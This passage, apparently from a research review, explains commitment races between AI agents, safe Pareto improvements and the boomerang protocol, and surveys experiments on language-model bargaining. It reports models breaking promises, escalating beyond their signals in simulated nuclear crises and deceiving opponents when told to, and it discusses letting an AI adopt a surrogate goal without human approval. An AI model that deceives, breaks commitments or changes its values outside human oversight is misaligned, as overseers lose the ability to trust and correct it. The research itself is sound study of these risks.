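Step 3 requires the proposals to match, so the original disagreement can return. Fair might propose a lottery with even odds, while Hawk proposes one that it would win 80% of the time. Oesterheld and Conitzer call this the SPI selection problem.

DiGiovanni and colleagues give a partial answer with an example of two AI assistants scheduling a meeting. In each pair of payoffs, the first assistant's comes first.

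| Outcome | Payoffs |
|---|---|
| Both choose slot 1 | 3, 1 |
| Both choose slot 2 | 1, 3 |
| Both choose slot 3 | 1, 1 |
| They choose different slots | 0, 0 |

If each assistant insists on its favourite slot, both get nothing. Each can then announce a set of outcomes it would accept, instead of proposing a single replacement. If the sets overlap, a fixed rule picks an outcome from the overlap, chosen so that no other outcome there is better for both. The first assistant's set might include slot 1, slot 3 and everything in between. It would get a payoff of 3 if the second assistant was also willing to accept slot 1, and a payoff of 1 if the second would go no further than slot 3.

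Each assistant's set has to depend on the other's program. If the first assistant always offered slot 3, the rule might pick it even when the second would have accepted something better for the first. The assistants must also use the same rule for picking from the overlap, but they have no reason to fight over which one, because each can adjust its set to get the same result under either rule. DiGiovanni and colleagues compare agreeing on a rule to agreeing on a programming language.

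Their main theorem concerns the least that each player could get in any efficient outcome. For each assistant, this is 1, its payoff from giving in to the other's favourite slot. Under the theorem's assumptions, a player never expects to lose by also accepting outcomes that raise the other side's payoff to that level but no further. If both players do this, neither gets less than it would by conceding fully.

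This avoids rewarding greed in the sense that a player that makes a greedy demand, clashes and then accepts the fallback gets no more than it could have had by giving in from the start.

The guarantee is modest when the agents are dividing something. If an agent that concedes fully in the demand game gets nothing, a clash that also leaves it with nothing is no worse, so the theorem adds no protection. But if a clash would also destroy 95 units on each side, the fallback saves all 95. DiGiovanni and colleagues show that no higher guarantee holds in general, because players with conflicting interests can always have beliefs under which they do no better.

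The theorem assumes that the players submit their programs independently, and that each program can read the other exactly and always reaches an answer. Indifferent players must choose to accept more outcomes rather than fewer. Players must also be certain that nobody will respond to their willingness to renegotiate, or to their extra offers, in a way that leaves them worse off. DiGiovanni says that the main argument seems to work without simultaneous submission, but that this needs checking.

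### Do cheaper clashes invite bigger demands?

The fallback gives a greedy player the same payoff as conceding would. Without it, an assistant facing a stubborn opponent gets 0 if it insists on its own slot and 1 if it gives in. With it, the assistant gets 1 either way. An assistant that can rely on the fallback therefore loses nothing by insisting, and neither assistant has a reason to concede.

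DiGiovanni compares this to moral hazard, the tendency of insured people to take more risks. Like Clippy, an agent that expects its rival to demand more as a result may refuse to take part. The natural solution is to take part only if the rival's demands don't rise in response, and the agenda describes two ways to make this condition precise.

An agent satisfies participation independence if it demands what it would have demanded had the other side declined to take part. It satisfies foreknowledge independence if it demands what it would have demanded had it known in advance that the other side would decline. Suppose an agent expects most rivals to take part in an SPI, so it demands 60% from every rival. If it had known that a particular rival would decline, it would have demanded only 50% from that rival. The agent satisfies participation independence, because its demand doesn't depend on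 what the rival does. But it violates foreknowledge independence, and a rival that declines faces the larger demand and a real conflict.

Participation independence holds automatically when the players choose their programs independently. Researchers disagree about whether foreknowledge independence is also necessary. It is appealing because it prevents an SPI from making conflict with non-participants more likely.

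The 2024 paper's no-punishment assumptions rest on a similar idea. If A offers a fallback only to rivals that don't bargain harder against agents using SPIs, a rival that does bargain harder would lose the fallback. But the published algorithm has a flaw, acknowledged in the agenda, because it offers the fallback unconditionally and a rival therefore has little to lose by bargaining harder. Making the offer conditional seems to solve this, though DiGiovanni says the formal details still need confirming. Rivals might also set their demands using only crude information, such as whether an agent uses SPIs at all, and bargain harder against every agent that does.

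Kovařík, who co-wrote the papers on simulation, has objected that SPIs work fully as intended only if everyone otherwise behaves as though SPIs did not exist. Suppose a caravan crosses a forest where bandits demand a share of its goods. If the bandits are armed, each side gets 3 when the caravan gives in and −2 when it resists. An SPI would have the bandits come unarmed and the caravan respond as if they were armed. Giving in would then leave each side with 4, and resisting would leave the caravan with 9 and the bandits with −1. Both sides gain if the caravan behaves as before. But the merchant who sends the caravan can see that resisting has become safe and orders it to resist, so the bandits get −1 instead of the 3 they used to get.

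A merchant can exploit the arrangement without intending to, because merchants who happen to hire stubborn guards will prosper and others may copy them. Bandits who can commit first would refuse to disarm, because refusing forces the caravan to give in. Bandits who can't commit first may give up banditry for farming. Losing bandits may be good, but if they were rangers collecting a fee for keeping monsters out of the forest, their departure would leave the merchant worse off too.

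Oesterheld accepted that the players must not change their behaviour in this way, but thought they could often ensure that they didn't. For example, two clients could hire lawyers to negotiate for them, with contracts that tie each lawyer's pay to the payoffs of the modified game. The lawyers would then have reason to take the harmless threats seriously, even if their clients asked them not to. He conceded that a client might respond by hiring a more aggressive lawyer. The problem is smaller if an agent adopts a surrogate goal and makes all its later decisions with that goal.

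Kovařík also asked why people don't already use SPIs if they work so well. Perhaps they do, as when people in an argument shout instead of hitting each other. Some uses would be harmful. For example, companies might agree to replace a price war with something less expensive for themselves, even though the price war benefits their customers.

### Better than the default, but is it the best option?

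Oesterheld, who proposed SPIs, has pointed out that proving an SPI is better than the default doesn't prove that an agent should choose it, because a third option might be even better. Bob may do better with a surrogate goal than with his original policy of giving in 40% of the time, but he might do better still by refusing every threat, if Alice would then stop making them.

One response is to look for improvements on every possible policy instead of on one default, as DiGiovanni and colleagues try to do. If Bob prefers to refuse every threat, his renegotiation program uses that policy as its default and searches for something better only if the policy leads to a clash. Oesterheld also suggests splitting the decision in two, so that an agent adopts a surrogate goal before considering further commitments.

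It matters whether an agent adopts a surrogate goal before or after it sets its demands. An agent that already has the surrogate goal dislikes the harmless threats, so it has a reason not to provoke them. If it sets its demands first, knowing that any threats will target something it doesn't yet care about, it has less reason to be careful. Hastily committing to demands could therefore rule out a surrogate goal that would have worked if the agent had adopted it earlier.

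DiGiovanni calls this kind of loss "lock-out". Early decisions may leave other agents with no incentive to take part in an SPI, or may make one impossible to carry out. For instance, developers might forbid an AI system to change its values without human approval. This is sensible, but if a war between AI systems killed everyone who could give approval, the system could never adopt a surrogate goal. The developers could prevent this by making an exception for surrogate goals when the system cannot consult a human.

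DiGiovanni expects capable AI systems to use SPIs by default, but isn't confident enough to rely on that. Since publishing the agenda in April 2026, the Center on Long-Term Risk has posted a short report on whether models make commitments that unwisely rule out SPIs, and has begun building a benchmark of how well models reason about SPIs. Its *Summer Update 2026* (2026) also announced a four-week online course for August, partly to find new researchers, because a lack of staff was holding back the work. The center's *Research* page lists later posts, including one on why an agent might opt out of SPIs. The agent might want to make higher demands, signal aggressiveness, or hold out for a different SPI. The center has also published plans for continuing the agenda in 2027.

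### Improvements that others can check afterwards

The instruction to bargain as if armed is hard to verify, because the other side has to know what a representative really cares about. Sauerberg and Oesterheld have studied commitments that others can check by watching what the players do. One type is disarmament, a promise not to use certain moves. Another is a token game, in which the players promise what they will really do for each combination of token moves, then write down their token moves on paper, which have no effect in themselves. In a third type, the players make promises that depend on how they would have played by default, which requires that they can credibly reveal this.

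For some of these settings, there are efficient methods for deciding whether an SPI exists. Other versions of the question are NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem whose solutions are quick to check, and some are at least as hard as deciding whether two networks have the same structure. In a large game, agents may therefore be unable to find an SPI quickly, even if they know one would help them.

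In *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) let players burn money, pay each other, or make contracts with outsiders. One example is a version of Chicken in which the second driver can also concede. Conceding gives the first driver 8 and the second 0, so the second driver would never normally do it, but the token game makes use of this option.

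| Moves | Original payoffs | Token game payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| Only the first driver dares | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| Only the second driver dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

For example, if only the first driver writes "dare", the second really concedes and receives 3 from the first, which leaves the first with 5 and the second with 3. Every payoff in the token game is half the original payoff plus 2.5. The drivers face the same choices on a different scale, so they should write the moves they would have made in the original game. Whatever they write, they end up at least as well off as if they had made those moves in the original game, and nobody has to pretend that a harmless outcome is harmful.

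Keeping all payoffs to scale also limits the method. In the race for 6 of 10 units, the payoffs of 6 and 4, 5 and 5, and 4 and 6 already use all 10 units, so no commitment between the two agents can improve any of these outcomes for one without hurting the other. If those payoffs have to stay fixed, so does the whole scale, and the agents can't improve the clash either, even by burning money or paying each other.

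An outsider can get around this. Suppose the agents agree to turn every payoff into 0.9 times its original value plus 0.6. A payoff of 6 stays at 6, 5 becomes 5.1, 4 becomes 4.2 and 0 becomes 0.6. If the agents' written moves don't clash, their new payoffs add up to 10.2, so the outsider adds 0.2 to the 10 available. If the written moves do clash, the agents keep 0.6 each and give the outsider the remaining 8.8 instead of fighting. If clashes happen 4% of the time, the outsider gains 0.16 on average and each agent's average payoff rises from 4.8 to 4.92.

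Sauerberg and Oesterheld prove that such contracts can produce an SPI in almost any game where the players' total payoff isn't fixed. But the outsider has to believe that the agents might clash. If the agents had secretly agreed to split the units evenly, the outsider would lose 0.2 every time. In randomly generated games, the new methods produced SPIs much more often than earlier methods did, and payments between the players helped especially.

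### Giving every commitment time to come back

Another proposal, the boomerang protocol, tries to prevent clashes by delaying when commitments become binding. An agent registers its commitment with a shared system, which records the time. The agent can withdraw the commitment until a fixed delay has passed, after which it is final. The name refers to the game of Chicken, in which a driver can commit by throwing the steering wheel out of the window. Under the protocol, the wheel comes back and the driver has one last chance to catch it.

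Before the delay ends, each agent submits its final decision in a sealed form that nobody can read but anyone can later check. An agent can make its decision depend on another agent's only if the other agent's commitment becomes final first. So if two drivers both commit to going straight, only the driver whose commitment becomes final later can submit "I withdraw if the other driver doesn't".

Suppose the delay is one minute, and Alice commits one second before Bob. Going straight alone is worth 10, swerving is worth −20 because it ruins the paintwork, and a crash is worth −100 to each driver. Alice decides to stand firm, while Bob submits the conditional decision and swerves. They avoid a crash, but Bob loses 20. During the delay, he may think of something better, such as both cars stopping while he declares Alice the braver driver and pays her 1. This would leave her with 11 and him with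 −1. Another rule lets an agent make its earlier commitment depend on a later one, if both agents agree. Alice can therefore withdraw without trusting Bob to keep his word.

The protocol replaces the race to make a binding commitment with a race to register a tentative one. If both agents in the demand game try to register a demand for 9, the one whose message arrives first can expect 9 units and the other 1. A few milliseconds of network delay may decide which agent is first. The new race is less dangerous than the original, because the agents can think before their commitments become binding and withdraw foolish ones. But it still rewards agents for demanding a lot before they have thought. The protocol also doesn't force the later agent to give way, so if Bob registers second, he could stand firm and hope that Alice backs down.

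Someone has to run the system and reject commitments that break the rules. The proposal's candidates are a blockchain network such as Ethereum or a powerful international body, and its main stated challenge is persuading one of them to adopt the rules. Agents could also make binding commitments elsewhere, so the shared system would have to be cheaper or more credible. Once most agents used it, they might penalise those who didn't. Agents would probably accept the rules more readily before anyone knew who would be fastest.

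Even then, an agent could announce its decision and pay a trusted third party to submit it in sealed form, which would make the commitment credible before the delay was over. Simulation can also make the official delay ineffective. If S can read R's code and see that R will never withdraw, R is already committed as far as S is concerned.

### How the two approaches meet the six requirements

SPIs are most useful when agents disagree about what is fair. Agents A and B, who followed different bargaining solutions, could keep their incompatible demands and still avoid fighting over them. The boomerang protocol also works without agreement on fairness, but it does so by favouring whoever registered first.

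Neither approach removes the incentive to commit early. An SPI is designed to preserve each side's bargaining power, so a rival that would gain by fixing its demand at 9 without an SPI would still gain with one. Unless the agents keep their demands independent of the SPI, early commitment may even become more attractive, because a clash does less harm. An agent that wants to deter greedy demands could combine an SPI with Yudkowsky's rule. It would refuse as often as under the rule alone and lose less from each refusal. But the rival would also lose less, so the agent would have to calculate its acceptance rates from the rival's reduced losses.

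Rivals that committed in ignorance are a serious gap in these methods. A renegotiation program helps only if the rival has one too, and a rival that bound itself before it had heard of SPIs may not. A surrogate goal works against a rival that hasn't yet chosen its threat, but not against one already bound to carry out a harmful threat. The boomerang protocol handles ignorant rivals well if their commitments are still tentative, but doesn't help once they are final.

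An agent with a renegotiation program can keep learning, and can change its default policy before it submits the program. A surrogate goal is less flexible because threateners must be able to rely on it. Under the boomerang protocol, agents can correct mistakes they discover during the delay. A one-minute delay might be long enough for two programs dividing 10 units, but too short to correct a misconception about fairness that takes years to notice.

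Both approaches leave loopholes for a rival that can simulate the agent. The rival could search for harmless threats that are much less burdensome for it than the agent assumed, or for ways of bargaining harder that the agent doesn't count as raising a demand. Under the boomerang protocol, the rival could predict a sealed decision without unsealing it.

An agent can adopt a surrogate goal, which is a form of SPI, without anyone's consent. This is an advantage over renegotiation, which needs a second willing agent, and over the boomerang protocol, which needs an institution that most agents use. But all three have to be in place before the demands become final. If the boomerang protocol were already running, its delay could give two agents with incompatible demands time to add a renegotiation clause.

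## Are AI systems likely to get into such races?

Kokotajlo, who named the problem, wrote at the end of *The Commitment Races problem* that he was "not certain that this is a big problem", although in September 2020 he added a note calling it one of the most important things to think about. The stakes worried him, because even a system that shared its makers' values might make bad commitments and end up fighting systems with other values. He therefore thought that solving bargaining might matter more than giving AI systems the right values.

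A race can start only if agents can bind themselves, can learn of each other's commitments, and expect at least some others to give way.

### Why software might race when people mostly don't

People are bad at binding themselves. Schelling's house buyer needed an enforceable bet, and someone who swears an oath can still break it. An AI system might only have to change its code. Kokotajlo contrasts this with Inigo Montoya, the swordsman in *The Princess Bride*, who devotes his life to revenge only because his father was murdered.

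DiGiovanni suggests that AI systems might also make commitments by deploying subagents that have to follow instructions others can audit. This may be more convincing than a promise from the system itself, since a page of instructions is much easier to check than a large neural network.

Checking can still fail if, for example, the other side cannot inspect all of the code or the owner changes it after the inspection (*Conditional Recall*, 2025). Formal proofs about a rival's program are also hard to produce in practice. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) proposes using language models as approximate interpreters that read a rival's code and predict what it will do.

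Reputation may restrain AI systems less than it restrains people. Reputation matters less when the immediate stakes are higher, and Kokotajlo thinks threats between AI systems could be far more devastating than threats between people. A system may also doubt that there are other powerful agents who would bully it if it showed weakness, and some bullies may be hard to retaliate against. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) adds that people can start and terminate AI agents at will, so an agent may not have a stable reputation to protect.

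The race also depends on some agents best-responding, or on others expecting them to. Kokotajlo sees several ways an AI system might come to best-respond. Developers might build it that way on purpose, because standard accounts of rationality recommend it. The system might pick up the idea from its surroundings at an early, naive stage. Or best-responding might work well enough on most tasks that the system keeps doing it until it can redesign itself, by which time it is already thinking about races and caught up in them.

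He also gives a reason for optimism. An agent that understands commitment races has a motive to stop best-responding, because others will exploit it if it doesn't. AI systems also won't start out as pure best-responders unless somebody builds them that way. They may have learned some defences against exploitation from people, who have long needed them.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) warns that models trained on human data may acquire habits that impede human negotiation, such as assuming that one side's gain must be the other's loss, or favouring themselves when judging what is fair. This second habit would make clashes like the one between agents A and B more common. Competitive training could also favour aggression and spite, particularly if developers keep the systems that do best relative to their rivals.

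People may also make the bad commitments themselves. DiGiovanni worries that developers will make and lock in poor decisions about how early systems should bargain, such as training them to follow a fair policy with no other safeguards. Thinking hard about rationality is not much protection. A commenter on Kokotajlo's post knew of groups of people who were all trying to be rational but retaliated against each other because they were coordinating on slightly different principles.

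### Reasons for doubt

Another commenter accepted most of Kokotajlo's argument but doubted that it mattered much, because an agent will not give up more to avert a threat than the threat could destroy. If a weak agent can destroy at most 2 of a strong agent's 1,000 units, the strong agent will not give up more than 2 units to stop it, however cleverly the weak agent commits. If the strong agent makes the threats, it could probably have got what it wanted without them. Skilful bargaining then matters only between agents of similar strength, or where destroying is much easier than creating, and the commenter thought both cases were unlikely.

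Kokotajlo accepted that this might be true on Earth if one system pulls far ahead of the others and has easier methods than bargaining. He would still worry about acausal bargaining, which the commenter doubted would ever happen. The claim about destruction is the weaker part of the objection. Nuclear weapons and computer viruses can destroy in a day what took decades to build, so an otherwise fairly weak agent might still be able to threaten great damage.

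Making a binding commitment is also risky when the future is uncertain. A commenter pointed out that people are reluctant to make serious commitments even though they can go back on them, and argued that an agent that could not break its commitments would hesitate far more. On this view, the agent that best foresees the consequences of its commitments wins the race, since this knowledge matters more than speed.

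Losing flexibility can deter agents from committing, but only if the loss is large enough. Suppose that locking in a demand loses an agent flexibility worth 1 unit. In the race with a demand for 6, that removes the temptation, because a lone committer gains only 1 unit over an even split. With a demand for 9, each agent still commits 60% of the time instead of 80%, and they clash 36% of the time. The loss would have to reach 4 units to end that race. When agents can choose their demands, as in Ellingsen and Miettinen's model, a small loss from committing makes peaceful agreement harder.

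Kokotajlo replied that agents will take this downside into account and still commit earlier than would be best for them collectively. He also argued that the better-informed agent doesn't always win, because it may learn of the other's commitment and give way.

Games like Chicken include only the players. One commenter pointed out that a driver could throw away the steering wheel and rely on a friend to jump in with a spare, so even a complete reading of the driver's "code" might not show what would happen. In real bargaining, other people remember what each side did and may take sides. Kokotajlo makes a similar point about kidnapping, which is rare in most countries because governments suppress it, even though most people would probably pay a ransom for someone they love. Governments do make people pay taxes under threat of prison, which he regards as a much milder form of the same thing.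 He expects AI systems to argue, perhaps fight a little, and then set up norms and a stable government of their own.

That comparison assumes that the institutions will exist by the time AI systems make their first dangerous commitments. Kokotajlo notes that people make brutal threats and get into destructive fights most often where there is anarchy. Wei Dai adds, and Kokotajlo agrees, that many future threats may be unlike anything in human history, so people and systems that rely on human judgement may handle them even worse than today's threats.

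He also considers the objection that a system foolish enough to fall for "commit now, before the others do" would fall for many other arguments for acting before it's too late, and so would be too incompetent to hurt anyone. He hopes this is true but would not count on it. The objection also holds only if committing early is foolish, and it isn't foolish for an agent whose rivals give way.

Similarity between systems might help more. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* expects many AI agents to run on a small number of similar models, and treats this mainly as a danger because such agents share flaws. But similar agents are also more likely to make the same choice. In the earlier calculation, an agent tempted to demand 6 does better to wait if the chance that its rival will copy its choice is greater than one in six. This helps only if the agents take the similarity into account.

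### Can the problem wait for more capable systems?

If Yudkowsky is right that highly capable agents will refuse to take part in commitment races, researchers might leave the problem to them. A commenter on DiGiovanni's 2026 agenda asked why powerful AI systems would not solve the problem themselves, and how researchers could learn anything about such systems from tests on current ones. The commenter also thought that too few people work on AI safety theory for any of them to spend time on such a specialised topic.

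DiGiovanni agrees that some of the problem can wait, but less of it than such critics suggest. He argues that skill at other problems may not carry over. Commitment races are subtle and unlike most of what a system encounters in training, so an early system could get into one while it still understood them less well than human specialists do. In April 2026 he reported that current models were mostly poor at reasoning about SPIs, even when given a lot of background material. He expected models to take on more of this research soon, but a system that binds itself before it has learned to reason well about bargaining can't undo the commitment later.

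Several of his other reasons concern people's decisions. Somebody will decide what early systems may commit to, and researchers who have studied the problem can at least warn against the worst choices. Developers also need to know how often bargaining would go wrong by default to judge how cautiously to deploy even a system that does what they want. If they can influence only some of a system's goals and starting beliefs, it would help to know which failures those goals and beliefs make likely.

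DiGiovanni also doubts that there is one correct decision theory that every capable system will find. An agent judges rival theories partly by the standards it already has, so thinking longer may not change its mind. Even an agent that shared its developers' goals might therefore take a risk that was reasonable by its own standards but reckless by theirs. At a minimum, he would instruct systems to be cautious about difficult decision theory problems when they may have to act without consulting anyone. When they can consult people, those people also need to understand the problem.

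Some useful commitments also take time to make credible. For instance, a surrogate goal has to be in place before a rival chooses its threat. Making these commitments credible is a separate task from getting a system to do what its developers want, though DiGiovanni is unsure how much this matters.

The case for waiting is strongest for choosing the best bargaining rule, since later systems may well do that better than people can. It is much weaker for decisions that people will make before such systems exist, such as what a company lets its agents commit to.

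DiGiovanni defended testing today's models on the grounds that AI safety researchers often study current systems to prepare for more dangerous ones. He acknowledges in his agenda that nobody knows how well the results will transfer.

### What experiments with AI models have tested

A full test of a commitment race would have to let two AI systems choose between committing immediately and waiting to learn about each other, with a real chance that both would commit to incompatible demands. The 2025 and 2026 experiments described here test only parts of this.

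Some studies show that language models reason about commitment tactics. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) pitted three models against each other in simulated nuclear crises. Claude reasoned explicitly about commitment in 85% of its games, Gemini in 71% and GPT-5.2 in 62%. Gemini treated unpredictability as a strategy in 29% of its turns, Claude in 14% and GPT-5.2 in none.

| Level of escalation | Did what it had signalled | Did less | Did more |
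|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 84% | 13% | 3% |
| Middle | 27% | 3% | 70% |
| High | 40% | 0% | 60% |

A rival that had learned to trust Claude's signals in minor disputes would have badly underestimated it in serious ones. These signals did not bind Claude, so the experiment is evidence about whether models are credible, not about whether they would race to bind themselves.

Wyse and colleagues tested something closer to a first-mover advantage. In their game, two copies of the same model cross a board of 16 squares, paying for each square with a chip of the right colour. Each player starts with plenty of one colour and lacks the other player's colour, so they often need each other's help. Before moving, they can negotiate a contract. In one version, they agree how many points each will hand over if it reaches the goal, and the game enforces the agreement.

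The same player always opened the negotiation. Across six models, that player secured around 60% of the points in these contracts, even on boards where neither side was in a stronger position. In contracts about which squares each would pay for, the shares were close to equal. So speaking first seems to help in some negotiations, but an opening offer is not a commitment, because the contract took effect only if both players accepted it and the second player could make a counteroffer.

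On some boards, one player could reach the goal alone and the other could not. When the stronger player made take-it-or-leave-it offers in negotiations over points, it came out 7.4 points ahead on average. In tests with GPT-4.1, contracts promised the stronger player a net 12.9 points when the two could see each other's chips and best routes, and 5.1 when they could not. The benefit of seeing more doesn't contradict the argument that simulating a rival can be harmful, because the stronger player was learning how much the other needed its help, and the other had no fixed demand for it to discover.

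Newsroom America's *Yale Analysis of 15,000 Simulated Negotiations Asks* (2026) reports on a much larger study of bargaining between models, which compared five leading models to find out which comes out ahead and why. The university's announcement doesn't name the models or the winner, and nothing in it indicates that the study tested binding commitments.

The most encouraging results involve commitments that need everyone's consent. In *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment*, Zhu, Ganapathi Subramanian and colleagues (2025) trained agents by trial and error in games where cooperation is hard to sustain. Each agent proposes its own next action, sees what the others propose, and decides whether to commit. The proposals bind only if all the agents commit; otherwise, each acts freely. Zhu and colleagues prove that this makes mutual cooperation a stable outcome in the Prisoner's Dilemma.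 Their agents also earned more than agents trained by several other methods, including one that used contracts to transfer rewards.

Contracts also helped in Wyse and colleagues' game. Without them, players could promise to pay for each other's squares, but they broke 32% of those promises on average, with rates from 1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94% for a small Qwen model. Enforceable contracts about squares raised the share of games in which both players reached the goal from 60% to 79%. But no agent in either experiment could bind itself alone and leave the other to adapt, so neither experiment could have produced a race.

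A more direct question is whether models give in to a fixed demand. In *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining*, Ali (2026) had a Qwen model play three representatives, each told to get the best payoff for its own group. One representative made a single offer, and all three voted on it. If any of them voted no, every group got its fallback payoff. The representatives approved all 37 offers that helped every group. Each of the other 83 offers would have left one group worse off than its fallback, and that group's representative always voted no.

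A best-responding agent would vote the same way. Ali's experiment doesn't isolate the harder case, where an offer is unfair but still better than nothing, like the 1 unit that a rival leaves when it demands 9. It does show that bargaining can fail without any race. Proposers offered a plan that helped everyone in only 6 of 60 cases, although half the available plans would have. When Ali told them how many groups would gain from each plan, the figure rose to 31 of 60.

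The prompts in *GT-HarmBench* (2026) are better suited to testing whether models yield. In some, the other party has signed a legal agreement that commits it to a particular action, with independent monitoring and heavy penalties. In others, it has only stated its intention in a private message. Comparing a model's responses to the two kinds of prompt would show how far it distinguishes a credible commitment from an announcement. But the other party has already moved in these prompts, so the model has no chance to commit first.

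### Can models predict each other well enough?

A commitment that a rival discovers by reading code affects the rival only if it can understand the code. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, gave language models 239 programs for playing a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. The models had to predict whether each program would cooperate for ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. OpenAI's o4-mini was right 88% of the time after the researchers removed the comments and disguised the programs' names, and 84% of the time after they scrambled every name in the code. Programs that made random choices were harder to predict.

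In the demand game, committing to demand 9 is worthwhile if the other side predicts it more than about 56% of the time. A program that only outputs 9 is also much easier to read than most of the 239 programs. This evidence suggests that models from 2025 could already read code well enough to make a greedy commitment worthwhile against an agent that gives way.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had copies of one model, Kimi K2, write programs that could read each other, and let them rewrite the programs after each of ten rounds. Copies told to deceive their opponents where that was useful tried to exploit weaknesses more often than the others, but did not score much better than their opponents. One of these copies wrote a program that simulated its opponent's next move before choosing its own. Most programs relied on reading the opponent's code mainly in the first round, and the models then adapted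 to what had happened in earlier rounds. Because the models could rewrite their programs after each round, none could use a program to make a permanent commitment.

A rival may not need a model's code, because it can learn from how the model usually behaves. Affonso (2026) put 25 models through 38 games in 51,906 trials. The share of cooperative choices ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6, and the company that made a model was the best predictor of how cooperative it would be. Work from MATS, a research training programme, found that forecasts based on five to ten test scenarios accounted for about half of the variation in a model's behaviour in new scenarios, on average. A rival that knew which model it was facing would have much better information than the rumour about powerful predictors that the human relied on in the 10-dollar game.

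That information would help a bully only if the model tended to give way, which cooperation rates don't directly measure. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that recent models consistently defected in one-shot social dilemmas, whether or not they reasoned before answering. A best-responding agent would also defect, so this is weak evidence that current models might accept 1 unit from a rival that had committed to taking 9. However, a model could defect in these games and still refuse an insulting offer, as people often do.

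Models that reason alike might avoid a race by each assuming that the other will make the same choice. Chan (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction in Acausal Mixed-Motive Settings*, studied models that could influence each other only by prediction. A commenter on the paper thought the models showed some inclination to reason this way, which seemed to help recent models avoid defecting against identical copies of themselves. The commenter doubted that this would work between different models. A model that expects others to reason as it does can be exploited by one that doesn't, and the commenter saw some evidence that GPT-5 had this weakness. In a commitment race, such a model would wait because it expected its rival to wait, and the rival could lock in a demand for 9 first.
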